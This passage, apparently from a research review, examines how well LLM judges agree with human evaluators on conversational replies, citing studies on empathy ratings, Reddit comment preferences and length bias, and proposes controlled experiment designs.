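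The judges agreed with people about 70% of the time on these general conversations. On Reddit comments about academic life and legal problems, GPT-5.1 agreed with users' votes about 30% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance, so it tended to choose the comments that users liked less. On academic questions, it favored longer, more formal comments, while users tended to prefer concise, informal ones.

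The 32 features that people can understand explain only part of the judges' choices. They predicted those choices with a score of 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Features from a network trained to predict the choices scored 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of those had a reliable description. The method could suggest what to vary in a later experiment, but a feature that is correlated with winning may not be the reason a reply wins.

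### Where judges match people

Some LLM judges agree well with people, particularly about defined behaviors. In Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues' study of empathic conversations, the median weighted kappa between an LLM and experts was 0.60, about the same as between the experts themselves (0.58). Between crowd workers and experts, it was only 0.33. The LLM agreed with the experts most on whether a supporter encouraged the other person to say more (0.86), and least on whether the supporter dismissed that person's emotions (0.17).

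An LLM that matches experts may not match the ordinary readers whose preferences are in question. When the same LLM and crowd workers rated how far a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for or seen, their agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.13. The crowd workers' ratings also matched the experts' poorly on these qualities, so noise may explain part of the gap. Still, Zhao and Hawkins suspect that these social impressions explain evaluators' choices, and the LLM could not reproduce ordinary readers' ratings of them.

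In the study by Chi and colleagues, LLM judges also agreed substantially with trained raters, while ordinary readers often missed replies that endorsed a person's guesses. LLM judges don't always prefer LLM-written text. In the negotiation role-play, Lu, Jeuring and Gatt report that an LLM judge's choices aligned closely with those of participants, who generally preferred the human lines. But in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), GPT-4o played the part of a participant and did not accurately reproduce the behavior of 30 real people.

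### What a judge could do in the experiment

An LLM could list the points in each reply, mark its hedges and compliments, and check that a rewrite kept them all. These tasks are well defined, so trained people can label a sample and use it to measure the LLM's errors. How they measure agreement can affect which LLM they choose. The usual methods assume that each item has one correct answer. In a test with five LLMs that rated toxic comments, Guerdan and colleagues found that these methods could select a judge that performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

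People would still have to make the choices, and recipients would have to guess the hearts. Even a judge that usually picked the same replies as people might do so for different reasons. If people prefer specific comments and the judge favors long replies, they will agree whenever the more specific reply is also longer. That agreement could be mistaken for evidence that the judge chooses for the same reasons people do. Making every reply 14 words long would help reveal the difference, because the judge could no longer choose by length.

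Researchers could instead include LLM judges in the experiment as an extra group of evaluators. If the LLM's wording alone won 80% of the time with the judges and 50% with people, the judges would be rewarding a style that people don't care about. If the judges and people gave similar results for every version, that would justify using the judges to screen new replies of the same kind, but the evidence about why people prefer a reply would still come from the people.
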